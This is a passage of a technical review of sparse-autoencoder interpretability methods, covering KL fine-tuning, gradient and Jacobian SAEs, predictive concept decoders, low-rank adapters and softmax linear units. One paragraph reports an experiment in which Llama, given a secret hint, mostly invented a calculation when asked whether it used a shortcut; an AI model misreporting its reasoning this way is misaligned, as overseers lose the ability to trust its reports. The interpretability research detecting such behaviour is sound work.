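$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\nabla\mathrm{MSE} + \alpha\,\nabla\mathrm{KL}\right) = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{2}\left(\frac{\nabla\mathrm{MSE}}{\mathrm{MSE}} + \frac{\nabla\mathrm{KL}}{\mathrm{KL}}\right)$$

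so a 1% fall in the KL divergence is worth as much as a 1% fall in the MSE. Suppose a small change to the weights would lower the KL divergence from 0.40 to 0.36 but raise the MSE from 200 to 210. With α fixed at 500, the loss falls from 200 to (210 + 180)/2 = 195, and training makes the change. If α varied with the weights, the loss would rise to 210, and training would avoid it.

The results suggest that the KL term did influence training. Fine-tuning on both terms reached practically the same validation loss as fine-tuning on KL alone, which would be surprising if the combined loss had effectively been just MSE. Fine-tuning on KL alone gave a much worse MSE, so the own-layer term seems to preserve the reconstruction while barely affecting the predictions.

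### Results on Gemma and Pythia

For the main comparison, Karvonen trained TopK SAEs on 500 million tokens, either with the fine-tune on the last 5% or with KL and MSE throughout. The SAEs for Google's Gemma-2-2B had about 65,000 latents and a K (the number of latents active per token) of 20, 40, 80 or 160. The only configuration for Pythia-160M, a much smaller research model, had 16,000 latents and a K of 80.

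Across the experiments, the fine-tune reduced the cross-entropy gap by 20 to 50%. On Gemma it matched or beat full end-to-end training at K = 40, 80 and 160, in about half the wall-clock time. On Pythia it left a slightly smaller gap than full end-to-end training, also in about half the time. For very sparse SAEs (K = 20), the fine-tune did worse than full end-to-end training and had not converged after its 25 million tokens. Karvonen thinks more data or a different learning rate might fix this.

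At K = 160, ordinary MSE training alone did as well as full end-to-end training, or slightly better. The GPT-2 experiments didn't show how much of the end-to-end advantage would remain against a TopK SAE, but at least on Gemma, it disappears once enough latents are active. The comparison isn't exact, because Karvonen's end-to-end SAEs appear to use squared error at the SAE's own layer instead of the downstream term that Braun and colleagues recommend.

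### What the fine-tune corrects

Karvonen also tried correcting an SAE by training far fewer parameters, using a low-rank adapter. This kind of adapter leaves a weight matrix unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. If the adapter has rank 2, its correction to the decoder can move the reconstruction only within one fixed plane of the activation space. A rank-2 adapter on the SAE's weights still achieved more than half the improvement of the full fine-tune.

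Karvonen also tried correcting the SAE's output by passing the reconstruction through either a low-rank linear map or a small MLP and adding the result back to the reconstruction. Each correction gave about 60% of the improvement from the fine-tune, but neither added much to an SAE that was already fine-tuned. The fine-tune also did slightly better than adapters across all the language model's layers, the method that Chen, Engels and Tegmark introduced in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Karvonen concludes that SAEs trained on MSE have a common source of error that several methods can easily correct.

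A rank-2 adapter can't replace a dictionary of 65,000 latents with a better one. It makes a simple, shared adjustment to latents that ordinary training has already found, yet it achieved over half of the gain. This weakens Braun and colleagues' inference from the GPT-2 results that the larger gap of local SAEs is a sign that they learn less important features. In three of the four SAEs whose weights Karvonen tracked, the fine-tune also changed the decoder more than the encoder, so it altered what the latents write more than what they detect.

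Part of the original argument may still hold. Karvonen tested the adapters on only one SAE, a TopK SAE with K = 80, whereas the GPT-2 SAEs used ReLU and an L1 penalty. The fine-tuning also leaves 50 to 80% of the cross-entropy gap, and missing features could cause part of that.

### Where the "48 times" comes from

Karvonen expects much larger savings in other settings than this halving of wall-clock time. In the paper's example of six SAEs at the middle layer of a model, end-to-end training could need up to 48 times as much compute to collect activations.

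If one forward pass of a batch through the whole language model counts as one unit of compute, ordinary training takes half a unit, because the pass can stop at the middle layer and all six SAEs can use the resulting activations. An end-to-end step needs one forward pass for the original output, a second with the reconstruction in place, and a backward pass, which normally takes as much compute as two forward passes. That makes four units per SAE and 24 for all six, or 48 times the half unit for ordinary training. This is Karvonen's 4 × 2 × 6, with four for the extra passes, two for not stopping early and six for not sharing activations.

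A careful implementation would need less compute. It can start the second forward pass at the SAE's layer and end the backward pass there. Because the language model's weights are frozen, it can also skip their gradients, which are about half of the backward pass's usual work. The step then takes roughly 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 units instead of 4, and the ratio falls to 24.

Neither figure includes the SAE's own computation, which is about the same under both methods. With a wide SAE on a small language model, that computation may be most of the total, so measured training times differ by much less than a factor of 48. Karvonen's Gemma runs also didn't stop early in the MSE phase, though doing so could have halved the compute used to collect activations.

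With the fine-tune, 95% of the tokens take the ordinary amount of compute and 5% take up to 48 times as much. At 48 times, the average is 0.95 + 0.05 × 48 = 3.35 times the ordinary amount, which is 93% less than end-to-end training throughout. Karvonen says savings in wall-clock time can also easily exceed 90%, but this requires activation collection to take up most of the run.

### Mixed scores on SAEBench

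To test whether the fine-tune makes SAEs more useful, Karvonen applied it for 15 million tokens to SAEs from the SAEBench baseline suite for Gemma-2-2B. The ReLU SAEs improved substantially on sparse probing and RAVEL but got worse on SCR and TPP, the two tests that Chanin's audit advises against using. The changes in the TopK SAEs were smaller and less consistent. They improved on SCR and TPP but got worse on RAVEL and on a test of removing selected knowledge from the model.

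When the SCR and TPP results are excluded, the fine-tune appears to help ReLU SAEs and to have a neutral to slightly harmful effect on TopK SAEs. Karvonen suggests that ReLU SAEs benefit more because they start with less accurate reconstructions and the L1 penalty makes their latents' values too small.

The SAEs that Karvonen trained end to end from the start did notably worse than the other SAEs on RAVEL, feature absorption, SCR and TPP, although their cross-entropy was comparable. They still did worse on RAVEL and feature absorption if SCR and TPP are discarded.

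Karvonen hypothesizes that the order of the data causes the low scores. End-to-end training can't shuffle activations, and each batch in this comparison was a single passage of 1,024 tokens, which tend to resemble one another. If that similarity lowers the scores, larger batches should raise them.

In one check of this kind, Karvonen ran the fine-tune on wide TopK SAEs with 2 passages per batch and again with 32, and found only minor, insignificant differences on SAEBench. This is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because an SAE already has most of its latents in place when fine-tuning starts. An SAE that learns its latents from scratch on one passage at a time could be more sensitive.

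The main comparison is a bigger problem for the hypothesis, because all the SAEs got the same passages in the same unshuffled order, including those trained on MSE alone, which scored better. Correlated batches can explain the difference only if they harm KL training more than MSE training. That is possible, and running full end-to-end training at a range of batch sizes would test it. The learning rate could also explain the difference, because Karvonen didn't tune it separately for the end-to-end runs.

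### Worse features, or a benchmark that penalises true ones

If the low scores aren't an accident of training, end-to-end SAEs may learn worse features. In the GPT-2 experiments, SAEs trained only on KL were unstable across seeds, which showed that a KL loss leaves much freedom in which features the SAE learns. The squared error in Karvonen's loss should reduce that freedom, but perhaps not enough.

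Karvonen also raises the opposite possibility, that end-to-end SAEs describe the model's internal computation more faithfully and score lower on SAEBench as a result. SAEBench tests for concepts that people have chosen and named, such as someone's profession or the country a city is in. The model's own representations may be more entangled than these concepts. If so, an SAE that matched those representations closely would score lower than one that separated the concepts.

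The RAVEL result makes it harder to believe that the end-to-end SAEs' low scores only reflect which concepts humans prefer. RAVEL scores depend on the model's own answers after an edit. In the same model, SAEs trained on MSE were better than end-to-end SAEs at changing one attribute without changing the other, so the model's later layers can respond to a change in one attribute alone.

It isn't decisive either, because people chose the attributes, and the model may normally use two of them together even if an edit can separate them. Worse features seem the more likely explanation on present evidence, but we would need a model whose features are known in advance to settle the question.

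The fine-tune largely avoids this problem because it starts from latents found by MSE training. Its most promising use may be circuit analysis, in which researchers trace an output back through individual latents. They have to include an "error node" for whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, and this node is often among the largest contributors to the output. Karvonen expects a smaller KL divergence to make such analyses more accurate, but the paper doesn't test this on any circuits.

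### Choosing latents by their effect on the loss

Olmo and colleagues take the model's output into account during training but keep reconstruction error as the loss. They measured how GPT-2's prediction loss responds to small changes in its activations and found that the effect of a change can vary by up to three orders of magnitude depending on its direction. MSE measures only the length of a change, which predicts its effect only weakly. A linear estimate from the gradient predicts the effect better, especially for small changes and in later layers.

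Their gradient SAE, or g-SAE, uses that estimate to decide which latents are active. Instead of the k latents with the largest values, it keeps the k with the largest scores, where latent $i$, with value $z_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$, has the score

$$z_i\left(1 + \beta\,|d_i\cdot g|\right)$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the model's cross-entropy loss with respect to the activation, and $z_i|d_i\cdot g|$ estimates how much the loss would change if the latent were switched off. (A KL divergence from the model's own output would be no use here, because its gradient is zero at the unaltered activation.)

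The experiments set β to 100,000, and average values of $|d_i\cdot g|$ were about two or three hundred-thousandths, so their product was typically about 2 or 3. Suppose one latent has a value of 5 and a derivative of 0.000005, and another has a value of 3 and a derivative of 0.000025. Their scores are 5 × 1.5 = 7.5 and 3 × 3.5 = 10.5, so the g-SAE ranks the smaller but more influential latent higher. The decoder still receives that latent's value of 3, not its score. Since only active latents receive updates, training gradually builds the dictionary out of influential directions.

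In the main experiments, on layer 7 of GPT-2 small, g-SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as TopK SAEs and did slightly less damage to the model's predictions. They also had fewer dead latents than TopK SAEs. With 32 active latents per token, 34% of g-SAE latents were dead, compared with 43% for TopK and 29% for end-to-end SAEs. These SAEs were trained on only about 14 million tokens, so the percentages might fall with longer training.

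The biggest difference was in steering, which means adding a latent's decoder direction to the activation to change the model's output. For each latent, Olmo and colleagues identified the vocabulary tokens that its direction points towards most strongly. On average, steering with a g-SAE latent raised the probability of those tokens more than five times as much as steering with a TopK latent did, and it affected other tokens less. The strongest latents in the two SAEs had about equally large effects, but the g-SAE's average was higher because fewer of its latents had no effect.

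Three human raters judged 384 samples of latents without knowing which SAE they came from. They found g-SAE and TopK latents similarly interpretable and end-to-end latents slightly less so. The g-SAE's steering gain therefore came with no visible loss of interpretability, although a gain should be expected because the g-SAE selects latents for their influence and steering tests that influence.

A more basic objection is that a g-SAE's choice of active latents depends on the token that actually came next in the text, because the cross-entropy loss does. The language model doesn't have that token when it computes the activation, so it is awkward to treat the active latents as a description of what the model represents at that point. Using the token could also make the SAE's effect on prediction loss look better than it should. Even after training, a g-SAE needs a backward pass through the language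 model to decide which latents are active. Olmo and colleagues found no significant overhead on GPT-2, but acknowledge that the backward pass could be a drawback in theory.

### Fewer connections between latents

SAE latents can be readable even when the computation connecting them is not. If 32 latents are active before an MLP and 32 after it, there are 1,024 possible connections for a single token, and ordinary SAE training does nothing to reduce that number. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) train a TopK SAE on each side of the MLP and penalise the connections directly.

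They measure a connection by a derivative. $J_{ij}$ is the rate at which output latent $i$ changes when input latent $j$ changes, with the frozen MLP in between, and the matrix of all these rates is the Jacobian. With $x$ and $y$ as the MLP's input and output, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{MSE}(x,\hat{x}) + \mathrm{MSE}(y,\hat{y}) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}|$$

Setting λ to zero gives two ordinary SAEs.

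Calculating the whole Jacobian would be impractical because, with 32,000 latents on each side and 1,000 tokens in a batch, it has about a trillion entries. But a TopK SAE has only k active latents per token, so only the entries between active inputs and active outputs matter. With k = 32, there are 1,024 of these per token, about a million times fewer than in the full matrix.

For an MLP with weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$, the chain rule gives this small matrix directly:

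$$J = W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{y}\,W_2\,D\,W_1\,W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{x}$$

The encoder and decoder matrices here contain only the active latents, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with the slope of the MLP's activation function at each neuron. Computing the Jacobian then takes only three matrix multiplications. On the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, training a pair of Jacobian SAEs took 72 minutes, compared with 33 for one ordinary SAE, so the penalty adds about 9% to the time needed to train two.

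The penalty made large entries in the Jacobian much rarer. On the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, Farnik and colleagues found that a λ of about 0.5 gave a far sparser Jacobian with only slightly worse prediction loss, and the latents got automated interpretability scores similar to those of ordinary latents. A much larger λ worsened reconstruction, almost entirely in the output SAE. The researchers count entries above a fixed threshold, and a low count by itself doesn't show whether there are a few strong connections or many that have all become weaker.

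A derivative describes only small changes, so an input latent with a derivative near zero might still matter if it switched off completely. To test this, Farnik and colleagues subtracted 1 from input latents, whose median value was 2.5. In 97.7% of pairs of input and output latents, the derivative predicted the size of the change in the output latent almost exactly. Most individual connections are close to linear, and the penalty increases the proportion that are.

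They also ran the method on a Pythia model with randomly reset weights. The Jacobian was sparser in the trained model, and the penalty achieved a larger relative reduction there. This control is useful because earlier work by some of the same researchers found that ordinary SAEs get roughly equal automated interpretability scores on trained and random transformers. A sparse Jacobian, however, partly reflects something the model learned in training. So far the method covers one MLP at a time, so it doesn't trace a computation through the attention steps or across layers.

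### Concepts for predicting text and answering questions

In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) at the research lab Transluce drop reconstruction altogether. They pass the activations of one language model, the subject, through a sparse list of concepts to a second language model, the decoder. The decoder must use that list to predict text or answer questions about the subject.

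The subject is Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For pretraining, Huang and colleagues split web text into a prefix, a middle and a suffix, which are consecutive and 16 tokens long each. The subject processes the prefix and the middle. At each middle token, an encoder maps the subject's layer-15 activations to 32,768 concepts, which play the same role as an SAE's latents, and keeps the 16 strongest. The decoder, a copy of the subject with a trainable low-rank adapter, receives these concepts in place of the text and predicts the suffix one token at a time. Training updates the encoder and the adapter together and leaves the subject unchanged.

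At this stage the target is the text that actually came next, not the subject's prediction. When Huang and colleagues trained the decoder to match the subject's predictions instead, the results were slightly worse. So the encoder can learn a concept because it helps the decoder, even if the subject does not use that information in its activations. In a second stage, they freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about the subject's beliefs, such as what it assumes about a user's employment. These examples come from dialogues in which the subject's answers consistently revealed the assumption, so they are closer to its actual behaviour.

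The decoder's answers can include information that the subject's own answers leave out. In one experiment, researchers gave the subject the answer to a hard question about prime numbers as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, the subject mostly made up a clever calculation. The decoder's answers mentioned the hint more often. They were best when the researchers removed the sparse bottleneck at test time and gave the decoder the full activations, so the best answers don't come with a short list of concepts that someone could check. When limited to 16 concepts, the decoder had some success only after 72 million tokens of pretraining.

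With the bottleneck in place, researchers can compare the decoder's answer with the active concepts. The subject model often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. The decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30% of such cases, while date-related concepts were among the most active more than 90% of the time. Earlier work at Transluce found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects this error, which is causal evidence for the explanation.

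The evidence for a claim about refusals is weaker. When the decoder was asked whether the subject was more concerned about the user or itself when refusing a harmful request, it mentioned legal liability about half the time. A concept related to legal contexts was highly active in 48 of 50 cases, but its description also lists full stops, so it might be just as active on harmless requests.

Huang and colleagues also compared the concepts with ordinary SAE latents trained on the same text. With fewer than 36 million training tokens, the concepts got better automated interpretability scores. With more data, the concepts' scores levelled off and SAEs with 50 active latents overtook them. SAEs trained on KL divergence also levelled off, at around 72 million tokens, and gained less from more active latents. Huang and colleagues suggest that predicting outputs may be too easy a task to teach the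 encoder enough. Training on MSE first and KL at the end, as Karvonen does, would avoid that problem.

In another test, Huang and colleagues added the direction for a known concept, such as oceans or denim, to the subject's activations and looked at the 16 entries in each dictionary that matched it best. For both dictionaries, these reliably included at least one related entry, but more of the SAE's entries were directly relevant. They conclude that ordinary SAEs may still be the best dictionary for studying the subject's activations.

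## Adapting the model to a fixed autoencoder

All the methods described so far leave the language model frozen. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark instead freeze an already trained SAE and retrain the language model slightly so that it predicts text better from the SAE's reconstructions.

### Low-rank adaptation

Updating every weight in a language model takes a lot of memory, because the optimiser stores extra numbers for each weight that it changes. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the cheaper method behind the low-rank adapters that Karvonen applied to SAEs. If a frozen weight matrix $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, its output for an input $x$ becomes

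$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

Here $B$ is a $d \times r$ matrix and $A$ is an $r \times k$ matrix. The rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. Training updates only $A$ and $B$, which together make up the adapter.

In Gemma-2-2B, a rank-64 adapter for the query matrix in an attention step has 5.9% as many weights as the matrix itself. According to *Gemma 2* (2024), a report by Google DeepMind's Gemma Team, the model's residual stream is 2,304 numbers wide, and each attention step has 8 heads of size 256. The query matrix therefore turns 2,304 numbers into 2,048 and has 4,718,592 weights. In the adapter, $A$ has 64 × 2,304 = 147,456 weights and $B$ has 2,048 × 64 = 131,072, for a total of 278,528.

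Hu and colleagues start $A$ at random values and $B$ at zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the original. If both started at zero, neither would ever change, because the gradient for each matrix is multiplied by the other. Permanently adding $BA$ to $W_0$ after training lets the adapted model run as fast as the original.

### Training the model around the SAE

For each passage of text, the model first runs with the adapters switched off to produce its original next-token probabilities. It then runs with the adapters on and the SAE's reconstruction in place of the activation at one layer. The loss is the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions. Its gradient passes back through the later layers, as in end-to-end SAE training, but the optimiser updates the adapters and leaves the SAE unchanged.

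The adapters are trained to match the original model's output, so learning facts about the training text that the original model hadn't learned doesn't lower the loss, whereas it would with a cross-entropy loss.

The type of SAE determines which layers can have adapters. The Gemma Scope SAEs use JumpReLU, so a latent is active whenever its value exceeds a threshold. Suppose three latents have a threshold of 2 and values of 3, 1.8 and 1.5 on some token, so only the first is active. If adapters in the earlier layers doubled the relevant part of the activation, the values would be 6, 3.6 and 3, and all three would be active. The later layers would then receive more information and the KL divergence might fall, but only because the SAE had become less sparse. Karvonen describes this as cheating. Penalising the extra latents would again require an estimated gradient.

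For JumpReLU SAEs, Chen and colleagues adapt only the layers after the SAE, because changing those layers can't affect the latents. A TopK SAE keeps the same number of latents active for any input, so Chen and colleagues can also adapt the layers before it, though this may change which latents are active on a given token.

### What the adapters recover

After training on 15 million tokens, the adapters closed 30 to 55% of the cross-entropy gap on Gemma Scope SAEs. Chen and colleagues varied the width, sparsity and layer of the SAEs, the size of the language model, and the rank of the adapters.

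They also compared the method with end-to-end SAE training, using TopK SAEs. On Gemma-2-2B, reaching a loss of 2.57 nats took 12 hours with adapters and 243 hours with end-to-end training. This speedup of about 20 times is the largest they report for this model, and the smallest is 3 times. On Llama-3.2-1B, a smaller model from Meta, adapters were 2 to 10 times faster, but the end-to-end SAEs finished with a lower loss. By this measure, end-to-end training was the better choice on Llama for a researcher with enough compute, and it also left the language model unchanged.

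Adapters made the largest difference when Chen and colleagues inserted several SAEs at once. This is useful for tracing a computation through several layers, but each SAE after the first receives an activation that the earlier SAEs have distorted. With seven SAEs, the model's loss was 7.83 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 2,500 for the correct next token. After adaptation, the loss was 2.78 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 16.

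This is the paper's most striking result, but also the one that needs the most caution. With one good SAE, the later layers still work roughly as before, and the adapters can make a modest correction. With seven, the unadapted model can barely predict text, so the adapters have to rebuild much of that ability from the SAEs' reconstructions. There is less reason to expect the rebuilt computation to resemble the original.

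Adapting also improved some of the model's scores on SAEBench, including SCR and TPP. The gains on those two are weak evidence, because Chanin's audit advises against both tests. Adapters placed after the SAE can't change the results of tests that use only its latents, such as sparse probing and feature absorption. Any gain on those tests must come from adapters in earlier layers, which change the activations that the SAE receives.

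Steering with the SAE's latents was more effective in the adapted model, and adapting the model did not harm its performance on tests of general ability. The adapted model is therefore better to work with when an SAE is inserted, but these results don't show that the latents have the same effects in the original model.

### The ten-million-fold estimate

In a footnote, Chen and colleagues estimate that adapting a model is about $10^7$ times faster than training one from scratch. The calculation compares 6 trillion tokens of pretraining with 15 million tokens of adapter training, then divides by the adapters' share of the model's parameters, about 3%:

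$$\frac{6\times10^{12}}{15\times10^{6}}\times\frac{1}{0.03}\approx 1.3\times10^{7}$$

This is an estimate, and nobody trained a model from scratch for comparison. The estimate also seems to use the wrong number of tokens. Google DeepMind trained Gemma-2-2B on 2 trillion tokens, according to *Gemma 2*. The larger figure may come from *Gemma* (2024), which gives "up to 6T tokens" for the previous generation of models. Using 2 trillion tokens, the estimate falls to about 4.4 million.

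Dividing by 0.03 is harder to defend, because training 3% of the parameters doesn't take 3% of the compute. If a forward pass again counts as one unit, ordinary training takes about three units per token. Adapter training also takes about three, because it needs two forward passes and a backward pass of about one unit. The total falls to about two if the SAE is in the middle of the model and all the adapters come after it, since the two forward passes can then share the earlier layers.

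Measured speeds also suggest that LoRA saves little time per token. When Hu and colleagues adapted GPT-3, LoRA processed 43.1 tokens per second on each GPU, compared with 32.5 for ordinary fine-tuning. This cuts training time per token by about 25%, whereas the estimate is based on a 97% cut.

Without the division by 0.03, the ratio for Gemma-2-2B is about 130,000, which is still a large saving for anyone who already has a trained model and an SAE. But sparsity pressure throughout pretraining could lead a model to form different features, so the two procedures aren't equivalent.

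### Adapting the model or adjusting the SAE

One can also reduce the cross-entropy gap by fine-tuning the SAE and leaving the model unchanged, as Karvonen does. Karvonen compared this with training rank-16 adapters on the model, using one TopK SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 65,000 latents, 80 of which were active per token. Both methods used 25 million training tokens. Fine-tuning the SAE did slightly better than putting adapters in every layer and took slightly less time. It did much better than putting adapters only in the layers after the SAE.

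The result for later-layer adapters matters because only that kind can be used with Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs. The version of the method that nearly matches SAE fine-tuning therefore can't be used with the SAEs on which Chen and colleagues reported their 30 to 55%. However, Karvonen tested only one SAE and one rank, 16, and a higher rank might narrow the difference.

The gains from the two methods also overlap, so a smaller gap after adaptation is not evidence that the language model needed to change. Correcting the SAE would have narrowed the gap about as much, and the SAE would still explain the original model. Karvonen's comparison covers only one SAE at a time, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning could also restore the performance of a model with seven. The evidence so far is better for adapters in that case.

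### Making latents easier to edit separately

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, adapt a language model to an SAE for a different purpose, which is to change one concept inside the model without disturbing others. Overlapping decoder directions make this difficult. If two latents' directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3, moving the activation 10 units along one also moves it 3 units along the other. Later layers may then respond as if the second concept were present.

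Miller and colleagues begin by fine-tuning an existing TopK SAE with a penalty on this overlap. With $d_i$ as the unit-length decoder direction of latent $i$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\|x-\hat{x}\|_2}{\|x\|_2} + \lambda\sum_{i<j}(d_i\cdot d_j)^2$$

The second term is zero only if all the directions are perpendicular, which is impossible here because the SAE has 65,536 latents in a space of 2,304 dimensions. But they can come close. The Welch bound implies that their average squared cosine similarity must be at least about 0.0004, which corresponds to a typical similarity of 0.02. At that level, adding 10 units of one direction moves the activation by only 0.2 units along another. Penalizing every pair would take too much compute, so each training step uses 1,024 random latents.

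Miller and colleagues then freeze the decoder, insert the SAE after layer 13 of the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B, and train rank-128 adapters on the attention matrices. The SAE's encoder can also change during this stage. Both stages use worked solutions to maths problems. The second stage uses ordinary cross-entropy loss, so the model learns to solve the problems rather than to reproduce its original predictions.

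To test the edits, the researchers found 12 latents that respond to men's first names and chose 30 word problems about men. They replaced the name in each problem with one of the 12, then switched off that name's latent and inserted one of the other 11. This gave 12 × 11 × 30 = 3,960 cases. With the strongest penalty, the new name appeared in the model's solution 74.9% of the time, compared with 62.2% without a penalty. Answer accuracy was about the same. In a separate example, they replaced the latent for "Mike" with one that responds to aquariums, and the model correctly solved a problem about someone called Aquaman.

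They also measured how much else each edit changed. In the table, "wording kept" is the share of the unedited solution's wording that appears in the same order in the edited one (ROUGE-L recall). "Change in latents" is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence, between the latents used in the two solutions.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Wording kept (higher is better) | Change in latents (lower is better) |
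| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| 0.000001 | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| 0.00001 | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| 0.0001 | 0.773 | 0.214 |

The strongest penalty gave the best results, but its advantage was small. Both weaker penalties did worse than no penalty on both measures, even though their dictionaries had less overlap. If overlap were the main cause of unwanted changes, one would expect results to improve steadily as overlap fell. Miller and colleagues call the results for the weaker penalties inconclusive.

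The test is also easy, as the paper acknowledges, because changing a person's name never changes the answer to the sum. Editing a number or an operation would be harder, since the change would have to carry through correctly to every later step. The comparison also can't show whether adapting the model helped, because the model with no penalty went through the same two stages.

### Which model the latents describe

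Karvonen objects to adapters partly because many researchers want to study the original model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their method. Once the weights have changed, an explanation of how the model uses its latents describes the modified model.

The work by Miller and colleagues is the clearest case. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, their adapted models score just below the 66.5 to 77.7% of 7-billion-parameter models trained on the same data. *Gemma 2* reports that the original Gemma-2-2B scores 24.3% with five worked examples in the prompt. The conditions differ, but the adapted models clearly have abilities that the original lacks. This isn't a flaw in the study, because Miller and colleagues set out to build a model that is easier to control, but it makes their latents unsuitable for explaining how the original solves maths problems.

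Chen and colleagues have a better defence, because they train the adapted model to match the original's predictions. Whether that is enough depends on what the explanation is for. If a developer plans to deploy the adapted model, with the SAE inserted, in place of the original, then the adapted model is the one to explain. Matching the original's output shows that little performance has been lost, and the two models needn't work the same way. Matching outputs may also be enough for someone who only wants a sparser model that predicts the original's answers on ordinary text.

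A model adapted to a fixed SAE can match the original model's predictions but reach them differently. Suppose the original predicts "her" from two clues, a woman's name and an earlier "she", and the SAE preserves the "she" but loses the name. Training could make the later layers rely more heavily on the latent for "she". The predictions would still match, because the two clues agree in nearly all ordinary text. But if a researcher deleted that latent, the adapted model would stop predicting "her", while the original could still have used the name. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the original depends on the pronoun alone.

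The small size of the adapters doesn't rule this out, because a low-rank change to the weights can still have a large effect on what a model does. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two can be enough to adapt GPT-3 to a new task.

The objection is weaker when all the adapters come after the SAE. The SAE then receives the same activations as in the original model, so every latent fires on the same tokens as before. Adaptation therefore doesn't weaken the evidence that the original model represents, for example, Arabic script at that layer, but it does cast doubt on claims about how later layers use that information. Adapters before the SAE cast doubt on both kinds of claim.

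Average agreement is also a poor measure of whether rare behaviour is preserved. If the original model does something unusual on one token in a million, and the adapted model differs from it there by 5 nats of KL divergence, the average rises by only 0.000005 nats. A training run of 15 million tokens would contain about 15 such tokens, so training would put almost no pressure on the adapters to preserve the behaviour. In a safety audit, that behaviour could be what the researcher is looking for.

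A researcher can check whether a claim about a latent in the adapted model also holds for the original by making the same edit in both. In the original, the edit adds or subtracts the latent's decoder direction without inserting the SAE's reconstruction. If both models' predictions change in the same way, that is some evidence that the original uses the direction as the adapted model does. If only the adapted model's predictions change, the adapters probably created the connection between the direction and the predictions.

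## Sparsity pressure during a model's own training

Chen and colleagues added adapters to a finished model, but researchers can also encourage sparsity while a model is still learning to predict text. Anthropic researchers tried this in 2022 by changing the activation function inside the MLPs, more than a year before Bricken and colleagues published their SAE results. A smaller experiment from 2025 added SAE losses to the language model's own loss.

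### Softmax linear units

In an ordinary MLP, each neuron's activation depends only on that neuron's own input. With GeLU, a common activation function in transformers, an input $x$ becomes roughly $x\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(1.7x)$. This leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the sigmoid with a softmax, which makes the neurons in a layer compete:

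$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i\cdot\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

The fraction is neuron $i$'s share of a total of 1. When one neuron has a large input, it gets most of the total, and the other neurons' shares are small.

Suppose three neurons have inputs of 4, 2 and 1. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, so the shares are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Multiplying each input by its share gives SoLU outputs of 3.38, 0.23 and 0.04, whereas the GeLU formula gives 4.00, 1.94 and 0.85. The second neuron's input is half the first's, but its SoLU output is only 7% of the first's.

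SoLU also weakens features that are spread over several neurons. The input vectors (3.46, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2) have the same length. SoLU turns the first into (3.26, 0, 0), which keeps 94% of the length, and the second into (0.67, 0.67, 0.67), which keeps 33%. A feature with its own neuron therefore produces a stronger signal, and Elhage and colleagues hoped this would discourage superposition.

With SoLU alone, models predicted text only about as well as ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller, and the loss in performance was greatest in the larger models. Adding an extra layer normalisation directly after SoLU eliminated this loss. The researchers trained models with 1 to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters), and each performed like an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size. Training slowed by less than 1%.

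To test whether the neurons had become easier to interpret, some of the authors rated 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary model at each of five sizes. Without knowing which model a neuron came from, they spent one or two minutes reading about 20 passages on which it fired strongly. They counted a neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

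In models of 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% in ordinary models to about 60% in SoLU models. In the 64-layer model, it rose only from 33% to 42%. With 60 neurons from each model, this is a difference of about five neurons, which could easily be chance. A 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but without SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model, so SoLU may not account for the whole improvement.

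These ratings provide little information about weak activations. In a note added after publication, Elhage and colleagues say they have become more pessimistic about the measure, because a neuron that responds to one thing when it fires strongly may respond to many others when it fires weakly. They think strong and weak activations are especially likely to differ in this way when someone is trying to make the strong ones readable, as with SoLU.

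### Features hidden in small activations

The extra normalisation may also have undone part of SoLU's intended effect. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides the result by their standard deviation. If every entry becomes ten times smaller, so does the standard deviation, and the output stays the same.

In an example with three neurons and two tokens, the feature active on the first token has its own neuron, while the feature active on the second is spread over two neurons.

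| Stage | Feature on one neuron | Feature on two neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input | (4, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| After SoLU | (3.86, 0, 0) | (0.42, 0.42, 0) |
| After normalisation | (1.41, −0.71, −0.71) | (0.71, 0.71, −1.41) |

After SoLU, the first vector is more than six times as long as the second. Normalisation then gives both a length of 1.73, so the rest of the model receives the spread feature at full strength. The researchers inspect the activations before normalisation, where they see two small numbers that they may well ignore.

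The same conclusion follows from the formula. The softmax denominator divides every entry by the same number, and layer normalisation cancels that division, so a model that used $x\cdot e^x$ followed by layer normalisation would make exactly the same predictions. Neurons still compete on a single token, since 3.38, 0.23 and 0.04 remain very unequal after rescaling. Elhage and colleagues suggest that SoLU models may have two tiers of features. Features with their own neurons dominate whenever one of them is active, and features spread across neurons have a large effect only when none of those is active.

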